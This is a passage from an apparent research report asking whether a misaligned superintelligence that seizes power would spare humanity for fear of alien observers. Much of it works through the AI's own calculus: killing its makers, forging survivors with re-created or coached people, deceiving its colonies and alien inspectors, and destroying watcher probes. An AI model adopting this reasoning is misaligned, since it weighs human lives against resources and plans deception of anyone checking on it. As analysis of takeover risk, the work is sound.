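Some civilisations may never expand, and the AI might meet these quiet ones by spreading into their territory. Hanson and colleagues estimate how high the ratio of quiet to expanding civilisations must be before humanity should expect any quiet ones nearby. They assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Under their middle estimate for the power, the ratio must exceed ten thousand to one before we should expect even one quiet civilisation to have existed in the Milky Way so far, and ten million to one before we should expect one to exist there now.

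Such high ratios would mean that almost every civilisation dies out or stays at home, even though a civilisation could cross the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years and the Milky Way is old enough for this to have happened many times. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that this might be because exponential growth is unsustainable for any intelligent species. If so, the AI could not keep growing either. It would be much less likely to meet anyone, but it would also lose much less by delaying its expansion to spare people, since distant galaxies would be out of its reach anyway.

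An explanation of this kind works only if it applies to nearly every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues observe that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the Fermi paradox would hardly be easier to solve. Hanson and colleagues add that a few civilisations that expanded could change most of the universe, even if all the others stayed at home. A misaligned AI might be one of these exceptions, and Cook allows that an AI that destroyed its makers could itself become an expanding civilisation.

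Other civilisations might be hiding. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) suggests that conspicuous species may tend to be destroyed, so that the survivors are the ones that keep quiet. Intelligent species might also keep quiet because they fear being destroyed. Either way, our failure to see aliens would be only weak evidence that there are none, and q could be higher than it looks. An AI that dismantled planets and surrounded the Sun with collectors would be extremely conspicuous. If something destroys conspicuous civilisations, the AI might meet it much sooner than Hanson's dates suggest, but such an attack would not depend on how the AI had treated people.

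Astronomers can rule out only the most conspicuous alien civilisations. Cook cites a 2015 infrared survey that looked for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, but it could have missed a civilisation using less. Hanson and colleagues suggest that if expanding civilisations change their territory only subtly, astronomers might one day find the borders as large, faint circles in the sky. If the changes are that subtle, the lack of visible aliens would no longer show that expansion is fast.

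### What the AI would know when it had to decide

The AI would have to decide whether to spare people in its first years of power, when its probes would hardly have left the solar system. Waiting a little longer for a sign of aliens would not help much. In the universe with 7,000 expanders, Cook puts the chance that light from one reaches Earth in the next century at about one in twenty million, assuming that none is visible already. Even under SIA, he finds the chance negligible over a thousand years.

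The AI could still learn a good deal without leaving home. It could build better telescopes and look for the faint borders of expanding civilisations, or for life on the planets of red dwarfs. Building its first probes would show whether travel between galaxies is practical, which Finnveden lists among his main uncertainties. Success would be evidence that other expanding civilisations exist, since they could presumably do the same. It would also be evidence against many quiet civilisations, because if expansion is easy and nobody has reached Earth, there cannot have been many civilisations able to try.

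The AI might learn most from chemistry. Much of the 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' estimate comes from ignorance about how life begins, which a superintelligence might be able to resolve. Suppose it found that life arises on about one rocky planet in 10<sup>40</sup>. Cook uses an estimate of roughly 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> such planets in the observable universe, so the expected number of other planets with life would be less than one in 10<sup>19</sup>. SIA could not then raise q, because it only shifts belief between possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Unless the AI thought it might have made a mistake, or that life could begin in some entirely different way, q would be far smaller than what the AI would lose by delaying even a month.

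## What aliens could find out about the treatment of people

Meeting aliens gives the AI a reason to spare people only if the aliens can tell whether it did. Turchin writes that he needs only the possibility that a hypothetical alien AI observes ours, but observation would make no difference if an AI that killed everyone could show visitors exactly what an AI that spared everyone would show them. An AI with something to lose would be unlikely to admit that it killed people, so the factor o has to compare an AI that spared people with one that killed them and did its best to hide it.

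### Light from Earth

The AI can't take back light that has already left the solar system. Aliens with good enough telescopes could watch Earth before, during and after a takeover, well before the AI's ships reached them.

The detail a telescope can make out depends on its width or, where two telescopes combine their light, on the distance between them, which astronomers call the baseline. To make out an object of size l at distance r, using light of wavelength λ, the baseline B has to be roughly

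**B = λ × r / l**

Osmanov (2023), in *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, uses this formula to show that two telescopes ten times as far apart as Earth and the Sun could make out a 10-metre structure from about 3,000 light years away. He assumes that identifying a building takes a million photons, or particles of light. A telescope would have to be several million kilometres wide to collect that many in an hour, and he thinks only a civilisation that used the whole energy output of a star could build one.

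Osmanov considers only observers in the Milky Way, and most of the civilisations in Hanson's model would be much farther away. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations for observers a billion light years away. They ignore the expansion of space, which makes little difference at that distance.

Aliens a billion light years away would need a baseline of 4.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, or 2.7 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, to see Earth as a disc and not just a point. This figure is for green light, which has a wavelength of about 550 billionths of a metre, and uses an Earth diameter of about 12,700 km and a distance of 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> metres. In slightly bluer light, the baseline would be 2.5 times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

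The aliens would also have to collect enough light. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, or roughly 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. If all of that is treated as green light, it amounts to 1.4 × 10<sup>35</sup> photons a second. After a billion light years, those photons have spread over a sphere with an area of 1.1 × 10<sup>51</sup> square metres. To catch one photon a second, the aliens would need a square collector about 90,000 km on a side, with about 15 times Earth's surface area. Only about two fifths of sunlight is visible, so a collector limited to visible light would have to be about 140,000 km on a side.

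A civilisation with thousands of galaxies could presumably build such a telescope, if it could also block out the Sun, which is about seven billion times as bright as Earth. Even if Earth appeared as a single point of light, its brightness would change as land, ocean and cloud turned into view. At one photon a second, an hour's light would be enough to measure that brightness to within about 2%. *Surface Imaging of Proxima b and Other Exoplanets* (2017) describes how to reconstruct a map of a planet from its changing light. In its simulations of an Earth-like planet, the method recovered dark solar power plants above the clouds and urban areas under bright reflective covers. Patient aliens might discover that Earth has oceans, that its air contains oxygen, and perhaps that someone had built on a very large scale.

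Aliens could not discover how people were living. To make out one 10-metre building, they would need telescopes 55 light years apart, and to catch one photon a second from it, they would need a collector some 500 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. City lights might be easier to detect, since *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond* (2011) points out that artificial light has a different spectrum from sunlight. But the lights would not show that people still lived there, because an AI could leave them on in empty cities.

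Aliens could use light to discover that an AI had dismantled Earth after claiming to have left it alone. Light would help them much less if the AI claimed to have moved people into shelters or turned them into uploads. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which is about how to govern human colonies in distant galaxies, notes that computers would probably look about the same from space whichever kind of mind they were running.

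Telescopes therefore give the AI a reason to preserve the planet but hardly any reason to preserve the people on it. An AI that kept Earth intact would already have accepted the longest of Greenblatt's delays, up to three years, so killing people would mostly spare it the risk of a rebellion. The evidence that light from Earth carries about people adds almost nothing to o.

### Radio and messages to aliens

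Aliens might also pick up radio signals from Earth. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away a civilization with today's human technology could detect such signals, assuming an hour of listening with the best radio telescope now planned or in use. The radar beams that astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids would be detectable from 12,000 light years away, NASA's transmissions to its spacecraft from 65, and mobile phone networks from only 4. The radar and the NASA transmissions have not yet had time to travel those distances.

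The collecting area an observer needs grows with the square of the distance. Scaling up from the figures of Sheikh and colleagues, an observer a billion light years away would need a dish about 45 million km on a side to detect mobile phone networks, though 15,000 km might be enough to detect planetary radar. But radar beams are intermittent and point at any particular galaxy only by luck, and Sheikh and colleagues warn that such narrow signals may blur beyond roughly ten thousand light years. Reading a signal is also far harder than detecting it. Miller and colleagues hoped that aliens could tell real survivors from copies by comparing them with old radio signals, but this looks plausible only for aliens who live fairly close.

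People could instead send a message while they still control the transmitters. The post *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes broadcasting that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence, and that nobody should run or build anything from Earth's later signals until they have verified who sent them. The message would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it treated its makers well, and commit us to doing the same for any AI they create. The post suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If the AI's ships travelled at 90% of the speed of light, aliens there would have about 280,000 years to prepare after receiving the message.

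A commenter asked whether a receiver in Andromeda would have to be as big as a solar system, and nobody gave a figure in reply. We can estimate one from a calculation by Sheikh and colleagues. Andromeda is about 200 times as far away as the 12,000 light years from which the instruments in their calculation could detect the Arecibo telescope's radar. Detecting the same beam from Andromeda would take about 43,000 times the collecting area, or a square some 40 km on a side. A receiver that size could detect a steady tone after an hour, but reading a message at ten bits a second, about the rate of the 1974 Arecibo message, would take a square about 3,000 km on a side. An advanced civilisation could build that if it had a reason to listen. The senders would also need a transmitter comparable to Arecibo, which collapsed in 2020.

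One commenter also objected that a civilisation spends only a couple of centuries both able to receive such a warning and still in need of it. Another pointed out that the message would give the idea of building an artificial mind to aliens who had never thought of it. Nobody knew whether aliens could decode the message. The post relies on an artificial language, CosmicOS, and one commenter wanted to test first whether physicists who had never seen it could decipher it. A supporter thought it safer to begin with simple pictures, encoded like an old television signal. The post answers the fear of attracting hostile attention by arguing that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to harm us probably knows already.

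Even if aliens received and understood every word, the message would hardly raise o, because they would learn that people existed and were worried, but not what happened afterwards. Aliens could compare a detailed record of humanity with the people the AI later showed them, but the AI would have the same record and could make its copies match.

The two halves of the message also conflict. Aliens who followed the warning would distrust everything that came from Earth, including true reports that people were alive and well. This would make it harder for an AI that had spared people to prove it, and an AI that expected to be disbelieved either way would have less reason to spare them. If the message helps at all, it is probably by getting the AI to think about aliens or by influencing how aliens respond, rather than by informing aliens of how the AI treated people.

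### What aliens could learn at the border

Aliens would probably get most of their evidence at the border between their territory and the AI's. In Hanson's model, this border is typically hundreds of millions of light years from where the AI started, and the AI controls everything on its own side. If the border were 500 million light years from Earth, an inspector travelling at nearly the speed of light would need a billion years to visit Earth and return, all of it in the AI's territory. Aliens who stayed at the border would have to rely on what the AI brought there.

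Aliens could compare what an AI had told each of them. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson says that each expanding civilisation will hear about, and even meet, thousands of others. An AI that gave different neighbours different accounts of how it had treated people would eventually be found out. It could avoid this fairly easily by settling on one account before its first ships left.

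Keeping the secret for half a billion years might be harder. Forethought expects distant star systems to gradually diverge from the civilisation that founded them, until some inevitably go wrong. An AI's colonies might diverge too. If millions of them knew that the AI had killed its makers, one might eventually sell the information to an alien power or no longer have a reason to lie. The AI could best protect itself by never telling the colonies. It could send out ships whose computers believed that humanity was thriving at home.

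Forethought concludes that nobody can reliably observe and punish wrongdoing across millions of light years. It proposes putting a superintelligent monitor on every probe before launch, with enough power to control the colony the probe founds and to audit what the colony's computers are running. Aliens could ask the AI to admit a similar monitor, but few AIs would accept a foreign one with that much power. A monitor that arrived after hundreds of millions of years could confirm only that people were alive when it arrived, and would need other evidence to show that they had been alive all along.

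### Forged records and coached witnesses

The obvious evidence for the AI to bring to the border is people. It could introduce them to the aliens, and they could share their history and art and describe how it had treated them.

An AI that had killed everyone could show aliens much the same thing by re-creating people from archived scans and giving them memories of a long and happy past. Scans of perhaps a few thousand people would be enough, because aliens could not count how many had been alive at the takeover. An AI that had spared people but treated them terribly could also deceive aliens by threatening the people or altering their brains until they praised it.

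The assumption that aliens could find out how the AI treated people may be the weakest part of the argument from aliens, and at least one of the argument's defenders has conceded this. If forging evidence that it spared people is easier than sparing them, the AI will forge it. Aliens who expect forgeries will stop asking for such evidence, and then even an honest AI has no reason to provide it.

The usual reply is that an AI that really spared people would want to make this as easy to check as possible. It could invite the aliens to send observers, and refusing to do so would look suspicious. It could also transmit a continuous record of human life, starting in its first year. Distance need not prevent this. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (2016) calculates that advanced civilisations using the same beaming technology to send and receive could detect each other's signals extremely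 clearly across the observable universe. Signals arrive in the order they were sent, so an AI that began forging a record only when it met aliens could not supply the early part.

An AI that planned ahead could fake the whole series. But to fool a sophisticated audience, it might have to simulate human lives in such detail, and for so long, that the simulated people were alive. If they were continuations of people who had lived before the takeover, the AI would in effect have spared those people as uploads, but not if it had killed humanity and invented new people to simulate.

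A secure AI should forge survivors instead of sparing people only if its forgeries are nearly perfect or if it doubts that aliens will care. Suppose that real survivors would convince the aliens 95% of the time and forged ones 85% of the time, so that o is 0.1. Suppose also that killing people saves the AI a month's delay, which is worth one part in 60 billion of its resources. Sparing people is then the better choice if q × r × s, the rest of the product, is more than one in six billion. If forgeries were so good that o was only one in a thousand, the rest of the product would have to exceed one in 60 million.

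That changes for an AI still fighting for control. If sparing people lowered its chance of keeping power by one in a million, and o were 0.1, the rest of the product would have to exceed one in 100,000 to justify sparing them. Such an AI has a stronger reason to kill people first and work on the forgery later.

### Watchers already here

Forgery would be much harder if the aliens had seen everything themselves. A small probe could have been in the solar system for millions of years, and *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* lists hidden observers as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox. A probe close enough to follow events on Earth would make o nearly 1, because its owners could compare the AI's story with their own record.

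If Turchin's 1% is an upper limit on the chance that aliens are already here, hidden watchers could add at most about 0.01 to the product of q and o. That is still ten million times the billionth of its resources that a secure AI might have to give up. Even if the true probability were a thousand times smaller, the contribution would be ten thousand times that fraction, before accounting for whether the watchers would care.

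The AI would presumably look for such probes, and might find and destroy some while taking the planets apart. But it could never be certain that it had found them all, or that none had already sent a report. Probes are also the only source of evidence that could matter in the AI's first years, when it has the strongest reasons to kill people.

Watchers who had already seen a great deal of human history without stepping in might well go on doing nothing.

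### Reading the AI's mind

Aliens might not need to know the AI's history if they could read its goals and dispositions directly. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds to check their honesty. If this proved difficult, an AI might redesign itself so that others could see it was trustworthy. Two AIs could also oversee the construction of a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests.

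Yudkowsky and Soares write about AIs that share Earth and have to decide whether to respect each other's property. Alien AIs would have less in common, and might think in ways that neither side had encountered before. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from the same supplement, they say that people are currently bad at reading AIs' thoughts, even though developers have full access to the systems. This is weak evidence about what superintelligences could do, but it shows that having access to a mind doesn't guarantee understanding it.

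The main objection is that letting strangers read its mind would be dangerous for the AI. They might learn what it can do, what it wants and how to exploit it. An AI meeting aliens at a border would not know which side was more advanced, so it could not be sure of detecting a trick in the mind the aliens opened in return. The aliens would also need to know that they were reading the mind in charge. The AI could instead show them an honest envoy that knew nothing of the killing, or a computer that changed its program whenever a scanner came near.

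Building a third AI together avoids part of this problem, because both sides can check the new design from the beginning without exposing their own minds. Each side would still have to trust the other to hand over real power and not keep a hidden fleet.

A defender of the argument from aliens can use these dangers to explain why history would matter. By presenting living people, the AI would show aliens something about its past while revealing very little about its own workings, and the aliens would not have to reveal theirs.

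This defence leads to a dilemma. If aliens can read minds reliably, the AI's past adds little to what they already know about whether it can be trusted. If they can't, they also lose their best means of detecting a forged past. The result depends on what else they can check, and on whether they want to predict the AI's behaviour or to punish it:

| | Aliens can check the past | The AI can forge the past |
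|---|---|---|
| **Aliens can read its mind** | Sparing people adds little as a signal but still protects the AI from a sanction | The same, unless the AI has erased or replaced its memories |
| **Aliens can't read its mind** | Sparing people can work as a signal and protect the AI from a sanction | Sparing people achieves nothing that a forgery would not |

The dilemma is serious for the signal version of the argument, which really works only in the bottom left case. It is much less serious for the sanction version, because aliens who want to punish the killing could easily find out about it by inspecting a readable mind, which raises o.

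An AI's past treatment of people could also matter if aliens can inspect its mind, but only within limits. They might be able to read what it wants today but not predict what it will want after rewriting itself for another hundred million years. If it had kept people alive for the last five hundred million years, that would be some evidence that its restraint was stable. Aliens might also use its record to decide whether to risk letting it inspect their own minds.

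The signal version therefore has the problem with averages described earlier, because the aliens who can find out most about the AI's past are often those who need the information least. Suppose there is an even chance that aliens can read minds. If they can, o is 1, but they don't need the signal, so r is 0. If they can't, o is 0.1 and r is 0.2. Multiplying the averages, 0.55 and 0.1, gives 0.055, but the correct figure is the average of the two products, 0.01.

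### The AI's estimate of o

Even if some of the aliens started billions of years before the AI, they would not necessarily be good at detecting its forgeries. By the time they met, both sides might have known everything useful about technology for hundreds of millions of years. The outcome would then depend on whether the best possible inspection beats the best possible forgery, which nobody knows.

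When it had to decide about people, the AI might be quite confident in its forgeries but not certain. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the aliens would detect any forgery, and that otherwise its forgery would work perfectly, o would be about 0.1. A range from 0.01 to 0.5 seems reasonable for aliens who make some effort to check. No one has measured this, so the range is a judgement about how uncertain the AI ought to be. A value below 0.01 would require the AI to be more than 99% sure that it could deceive a civilisation it had never met, on a subject that civilisation cared about, for as long as the two had dealings.

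## What sparing people would tell an observer

If the aliens believe that the AI spared its makers, they still have to decide whether this makes it a safer partner. Their answer helps determine r, the chance that the belief improves their response to the AI minus the chance that it worsens it. Whether they want to punish killing is a separate question.

### How far a belief should move

Here, a reliable AI is one that would keep an agreement with aliens even when breaking the agreement would be profitable. Suppose an observer meets an AI and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is reliable. The observer also thinks that 90% of reliable AIs and 50% of unreliable ones spare their makers.

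Out of 1,000 such AIs, 300 would be reliable and 700 unreliable. Of these, 270 reliable AIs and 350 unreliable ones would spare their makers, so an AI that spared its makers has a 270 in 620 chance of being reliable, or about 44%. The remaining 30 reliable AIs and 350 unreliable ones would kill their makers, so an AI that killed its makers has a 30 in 380 chance of being reliable, or about 8%.

Now suppose that unreliable AIs also spare their makers 90% of the time. Then 270 reliable AIs and 630 unreliable ones spare their makers, so 30% of those that spare are reliable. Of the 100 that kill, 30 are reliable, which is also 30%. The observer therefore learns nothing about an AI's reliability from whether it spared its makers. This is called pooling, and the signal version of the argument needs a reason why it wouldn't happen.

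### Why the cost has to differ

The standard account of signals comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive they are. In its main example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs a less productive worker 1, in money and effort, and a more productive worker only a half.

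Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive workers get it, and employers find that they were right to pay educated workers more. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have the same effect.

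The example depends on education costing the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Spence shows that everyone might still pay for education, because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive.

Sparing people can signal reliability, the way education can signal ability to employers, only if unreliable AIs would lose more by doing it than they would gain from the aliens' trust, while reliable AIs would gain more than they lose. It isn't clear why this would be so. An AI that delays its expansion by a month loses the same galaxies whether or not it keeps its promises.

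Sparing people could be some evidence that an AI is patient, because an impatient AI loses far more from a delay. An impatient AI is also a worse partner, since it cares less about what it would lose later by breaking an agreement now. But a patient AI isn't necessarily honest. It might keep its promises for a hundred million years and then break one when enough was at stake.

How much an AI gives up by sparing people also depends on luck. A reliable AI that was racing a rival might have killed people to survive, while an unreliable one that took power without a fight could spare them and give up almost nothing. Aliens who didn't know the circumstances might think the second AI was reliable because it spared people.

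One suggestion is that the AI could be much more generous than it needs to be, since a gift of a thousand galaxies would be more impressive than a month's delay. But if reliable and unreliable AIs value galaxies equally, an unreliable AI would make the same gift whenever it valued the aliens' trust more than a thousand galaxies. A larger sacrifice helps aliens tell the two apart only if unreliable AIs are more reluctant to make it.

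### The trouble with a low cost

Sparing people takes only a small share of an AI's resources, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy but also weakens the signal. Suppose that a good reputation brings an AI an expected benefit of one millionth of its resources. Every secure and patient AI that works this out, including any that intends to cheat, will spare its makers. Aliens then have no reason to trust an AI more because it spared its makers, so the expected benefit disappears.

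Sparing people would still be a useful signal of reliability if enough unreliable AIs didn't do it. Suppose, as before, that 30% of AIs are reliable and 90% of those spare their makers, and that aliens will trade only with an AI they think is at least 40% likely to be reliable. An AI that spares people would then qualify for trade if no more than about 58% of unreliable AIs did the same. The other 42% might not spare people because they are impatient, had to fight for control, or never thought about aliens.

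That last possibility means that spreading the argument from aliens has a drawback. If the argument persuades reliable and unreliable AIs equally, they behave more alike, and an observer learns less about whether an AI is reliable from seeing it spare people.

### When nearly every AI spares its makers

Killing people could be strong evidence that an AI is unreliable, even if sparing them is almost no evidence that it is reliable. The AI's incentive depends on the difference between what aliens would believe in the two cases, which can be large when nearly every AI spares its makers. In each row of the table, the observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is reliable.

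| Reliable AIs that spare | Unreliable AIs that spare | Belief after sparing | Belief after killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 30.2% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 29.8% | 81% |

In the third row, killing is rare among all AIs but ten times as common among unreliable ones. An AI that spares its makers gains almost no trust, but one that kills them loses most of the trust it had. This case supports the argument much better than full pooling does, because an AI would have a reason to spare people to avoid looking unreliable.

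The fourth row reverses the two groups, and killing becomes strong evidence that an AI is reliable. That reversal is implausible, but it shows how much depends on what aliens assume about a few unusual cases. More realistically, if nearly every secure AI spares its makers, the few that kill may be those that were about to lose a war. Reliable and unreliable AIs might be equally likely to end up in that position, and then the aliens could learn nothing about an AI's character from the killing.

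If no AI ever kills its makers, aliens have no cases to learn from. Spence notes that employers can hold a belief about a level of education forever if nobody chooses that level, because no evidence ever contradicts the belief. The same problem arises in Kreps and Wilson's (1982) *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, which models a monopolist that can either fight new competitors or tolerate them. In one version, both tough and weak monopolists tolerate the first competitor, because the next competitor would take fighting as a sign of weakness. Since neither type fights, competitors never find out that this belief is wrong.

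Kreps and Wilson reject this outcome as not very sensible and consider only what they call plausible beliefs, under which a record of more fighting never makes a monopolist look weaker. They can say what is plausible because they know what a tough monopolist wants. An AI deciding about people would have to guess what seems plausible to aliens. It would have a reason to spare people if it expected aliens to think that only a dangerous AI would kill its makers, and a reason to kill them if it expected aliens to think that only a feeble AI would let its makers live.

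### Kindness to the powerless

The percentages so far are made up. Whether reliable AIs really are more likely to spare their makers depends on whether those who show restraint towards the weak also tend to act in good faith towards equals. Nobody can test this on superintelligences, but researchers have tested something similar on people.

Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had 215 Oxford students each split £8 with a stranger who had no say. They could give the stranger either £1 or £3.50. The students then played a second game with different partners. The first player could take £3 and leave the partner £2, or could trust the partner with the money, which raised the total to £11. The partner could then give the first player £5 and keep £6, or give back £1 and keep £10.

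Only 23% of the students had chosen the generous split, but 80% of those shared the money in the second game, compared with 28% of the others. A first player who knows nothing about a partner has about a 40% chance of getting a fair share, and needs better than 50% for trusting to pay. Learning that the partner was generous raises the chance to 80%, which is enough to change the decision. By the same standard, the rise from 30% to 44% in the example about AIs would not be enough, because it stays below 50%.

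Most of these students did not know that the split would matter later. Gambetta and Przepiorka told one group from the start about the second game and that they could show their partners how they had split the £8. In this group, 32% were generous, compared with 20% of the others, though a difference of that size could be chance. The share who were generous and then kept the £10 was 11%, compared with 3% of the others. That difference is less likely to be chance, but it involves only ten students in all.

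The payoffs show why planned generosity might appeal more to students who mean to cheat. Choosing the generous split costs £2.50. A student who means to share gains £4 from being trusted, so being generous pays only if it leads to trust more than about 63% of the time. A student who means to cheat gains £8, so it pays at anything above 31%. The generous split costs everyone the same but is worth more to the cheats, which is the reverse of what Spence's model requires. An AI that planned to betray the aliens would likewise gain more from their trust than one that planned to deal fairly.

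The first players seem to have partly understood this. With no information, 46% of them trusted their partners. They were clearly more trusting when they learned that a partner had been generous without knowing about the second game. When the generosity might have been planned, or the partner might have been lying about it, the increase was smaller and could have been chance. The difference between these cases could also have been chance. The students who cheated as partners were the most suspicious. About 63% of them trusted a partner whose generosity was certainly unplanned, and 40% trusted one whose generosity might have been planned.

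Like a student who knows about the second game, an AI that spares people because of the argument from aliens has chosen the generous option because someone may ask about it later. Restraint would be the best evidence of character in an AI that had never thought about aliens, but the argument gives such an AI no reason to spare people.

*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports five online experiments, with 1,306 pairs of people recruited for each. In one of them, the first person in each pair could pay to help a victim, and could check the cost before deciding. The second person could then entrust the first with money, which the experimenters tripled, and the first decided how much to give back. Helpers who hadn't checked the cost were more trustworthy than those who had. The evidence that the second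 person trusted them more was mixed.

An AI that multiplied q, o, r and s and compared the result with c would have examined what it would lose by sparing people about as thoroughly as anyone could. If aliens learned how it decided, they might give it less credit for sparing people than they would give an AI that had never considered killing them.

These experiments are only weak evidence about AIs. The participants played for small sums, and the students among them were dealing with other students. More importantly, people who share with a powerless stranger and people who repay trust are probably acting on the same motives, such as a dislike of inequality or respect for a norm of sharing. A misaligned AI may have no such motives. It could keep every agreement because breaking one would hurt its future dealings, and still be indifferent to anyone too weak to make an agreement.

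However, aliens wouldn't know in advance that the AI was misaligned. If some AIs in the universe are loyal to their makers, humanity's survival might suggest that this AI is loyal too. The misaligned AI would benefit from looking loyal, as long as loyal AIs were common enough and really did make better partners.

### Other explanations for the survivors

Even aliens who trust the record completely could explain it in ways that do the AI no credit.

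Aliens might think that the AI was too weak to kill its makers, or that the makers are still in charge. If the aliens are looking for someone to rob, either conclusion could make r negative. But killing people who can't defend themselves takes little strength, so sparing them isn't much evidence of weakness. An AI that wanted to look dangerous would do better to show the aliens its fleet than to kill people. And if the aliens thought the makers were in charge, they might ask to deal with them directly, which could be awkward for the AI without being disastrous.

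An observer might also think that the AI had found people useful. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight could still have reasons not to take everything people have. If humans could punish theft, it might prefer to trade. If people could move to another AI's territory, it would have to treat them well enough to keep them. Even an AI with no rivals would leave people enough to keep producing, because it could then take more later. The worst outcome in his model occurs only if people can't punish the AI, can't leave, and the AI cares only about the short term.

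If aliens accept reasoning of this kind, they will see a surviving population as evidence of the AI's incentives, not its character. They would be more impressed if the AI had kept people alive long after it had any use for their work. They might also look at how it treated creatures that nobody was likely to ask about. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* makes a similar comparison in people. It subtracts what someone gives to a partner who can't repay them from what they give to a partner who can, and the difference shows how much of the giving was strategic. An AI that preserved its makers but wiped out every other species it found would score badly on such a test. To do well, it might have to spare many other species, which would increase c.

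Finally, aliens might see the AI's restraint as a leftover from training. Its makers presumably tried to train it not to kill people, and that narrow rule might have survived even though its other goals went wrong. The AI wouldn't have adopted the rule to impress anyone, so in that respect its restraint resembles the students' unplanned generosity. But the rule might protect only humans. *Cooperating to show that you care* proposes that when people make a sacrifice to help someone, they show how much they value that particular person. If the same is true of the AI, aliens could conclude that it values humans but learn nothing about how it would treat aliens.

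### Reputation and a single meeting

Economists have shown that even a selfish actor may behave well, or badly, for years to keep a reputation. A defender of the argument might therefore reply that the AI needs only a reputation worth protecting, even if it lacks a good character. But the economists' models require several conditions, and a first meeting after hundreds of millions of years lacks most of them.

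The best-known model began with a puzzle about a chain store. A monopolist faces a series of possible competitors. It loses money by fighting any that enter, but it might hope to scare off the rest. The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that this shouldn't work if everyone knows what the monopolist wants. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, since nobody is left to scare, so that competitor enters. The second-to-last competitor knows that fighting won't affect the last one, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier competitor.

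Kreps and Wilson show that a small doubt is enough to change this. Suppose competitors think there is one chance in a thousand that the monopolist enjoys fighting. In their example, a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%. If the monopolist then fights, competitors at least double their estimate of the chance that it enjoys fighting, because a monopolist of that kind would always fight and they had put the overall chance of a fight at 50% or less. Ten doublings would turn one in a thousand into near certainty. A monopolist that doesn't enjoy fighting would therefore be willing to fight early on to keep competitors unsure, and competitors stay out when more than ten of them are still to come.

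Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently reach a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They find that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often and when its owner values the future more. They also stress that past behaviour is a guide to the future only if observers think it might be part of a pattern.

An AI could use the same mechanism to look trustworthy. If aliens thought there was a small chance that it never harmed anyone weaker than itself, it might behave that way to encourage the belief. But in the model, the monopolist makes the same choice repeatedly, in front of the competitors it wants to influence. The AI decides about its makers once, with no known audience, and the aliens it eventually meets want to know whether it will keep agreements with a power that can fight back, which is a different question.

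The defender could answer that the AI chooses again every year to spare people, which would give aliens hundreds of millions of years of good behaviour to consider. But a year of restraint is informative only if the AI was tempted. Once it owned thousands of galaxies and people were no threat, killing them would gain it almost nothing, so even an unreliable AI would leave them alone. The first few years would reveal the most, because the AI was insecure and in a hurry, but the aliens may know very little about the pressures it faced then.

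The long wait also requires extraordinary patience. Suppose an AI valued things only one hundred-millionth less for each year of delay. Trust gained after 490 million years, one of the earlier meeting dates in Hanson's model, would then be worth less than 1% as much to it as the same trust today.

After the first meeting, the AI might deal with its neighbours for billions of years, and reputation could then work much as it does in the models. Other civilisations might also refuse to deal with an AI that had cheated one of them, which economists call community enforcement. Thompson cites a large body of research on people cooperating without a government to make them. But this would mainly give the AI a reason to treat its neighbours well. Once they had dealt with it, its record of keeping agreements with them would be much better evidence of its trustworthiness than what it did to its makers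 half a billion years earlier.

The old record would therefore matter most at the beginning, when each side had to decide whether to attack, trade or keep away, with no other evidence. That decision could be extremely important. Spence designed his model for situations like this, where people enter a market too rarely to build a reputation and observers have to rely on how much someone gives up to send a signal. As far as anyone can tell, honest and dishonest AIs would give up about the same amount by sparing people.

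To estimate roughly what the signal contributes to r, suppose there is a 10% chance that the aliens are so undecided about the AI that its treatment of its makers settles the matter. Suppose also that in such cases they count its makers' survival in its favor 60% of the time and against it 40% of the time. The signal then adds 10% of the difference, or 0.02, to r. These numbers are guesses, and whether r is positive is less certain than how large it is. If aliens were slightly more likely to see mercy as weakness than as good faith, r would be negative, and this version of the argument would fail however little the AI gave up by sparing people.

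## Whether aliens would punish or reward the AI for it

Even if aliens learn nothing from the killing about how far they can trust the AI, they might punish it for killing its makers or reward it for letting them live. That would also contribute to r, the net chance that sparing people improves the aliens' response. How much the AI should care depends on s, the share of its resources that it could gain or lose through that response.

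### Who the AI would meet

The aliens the AI meets might be an evolved species, an AI that still serves the species that built it, or an AI that killed its makers. The last is unlikely to punish another AI for killing its makers, because it would have broken the same rule itself.

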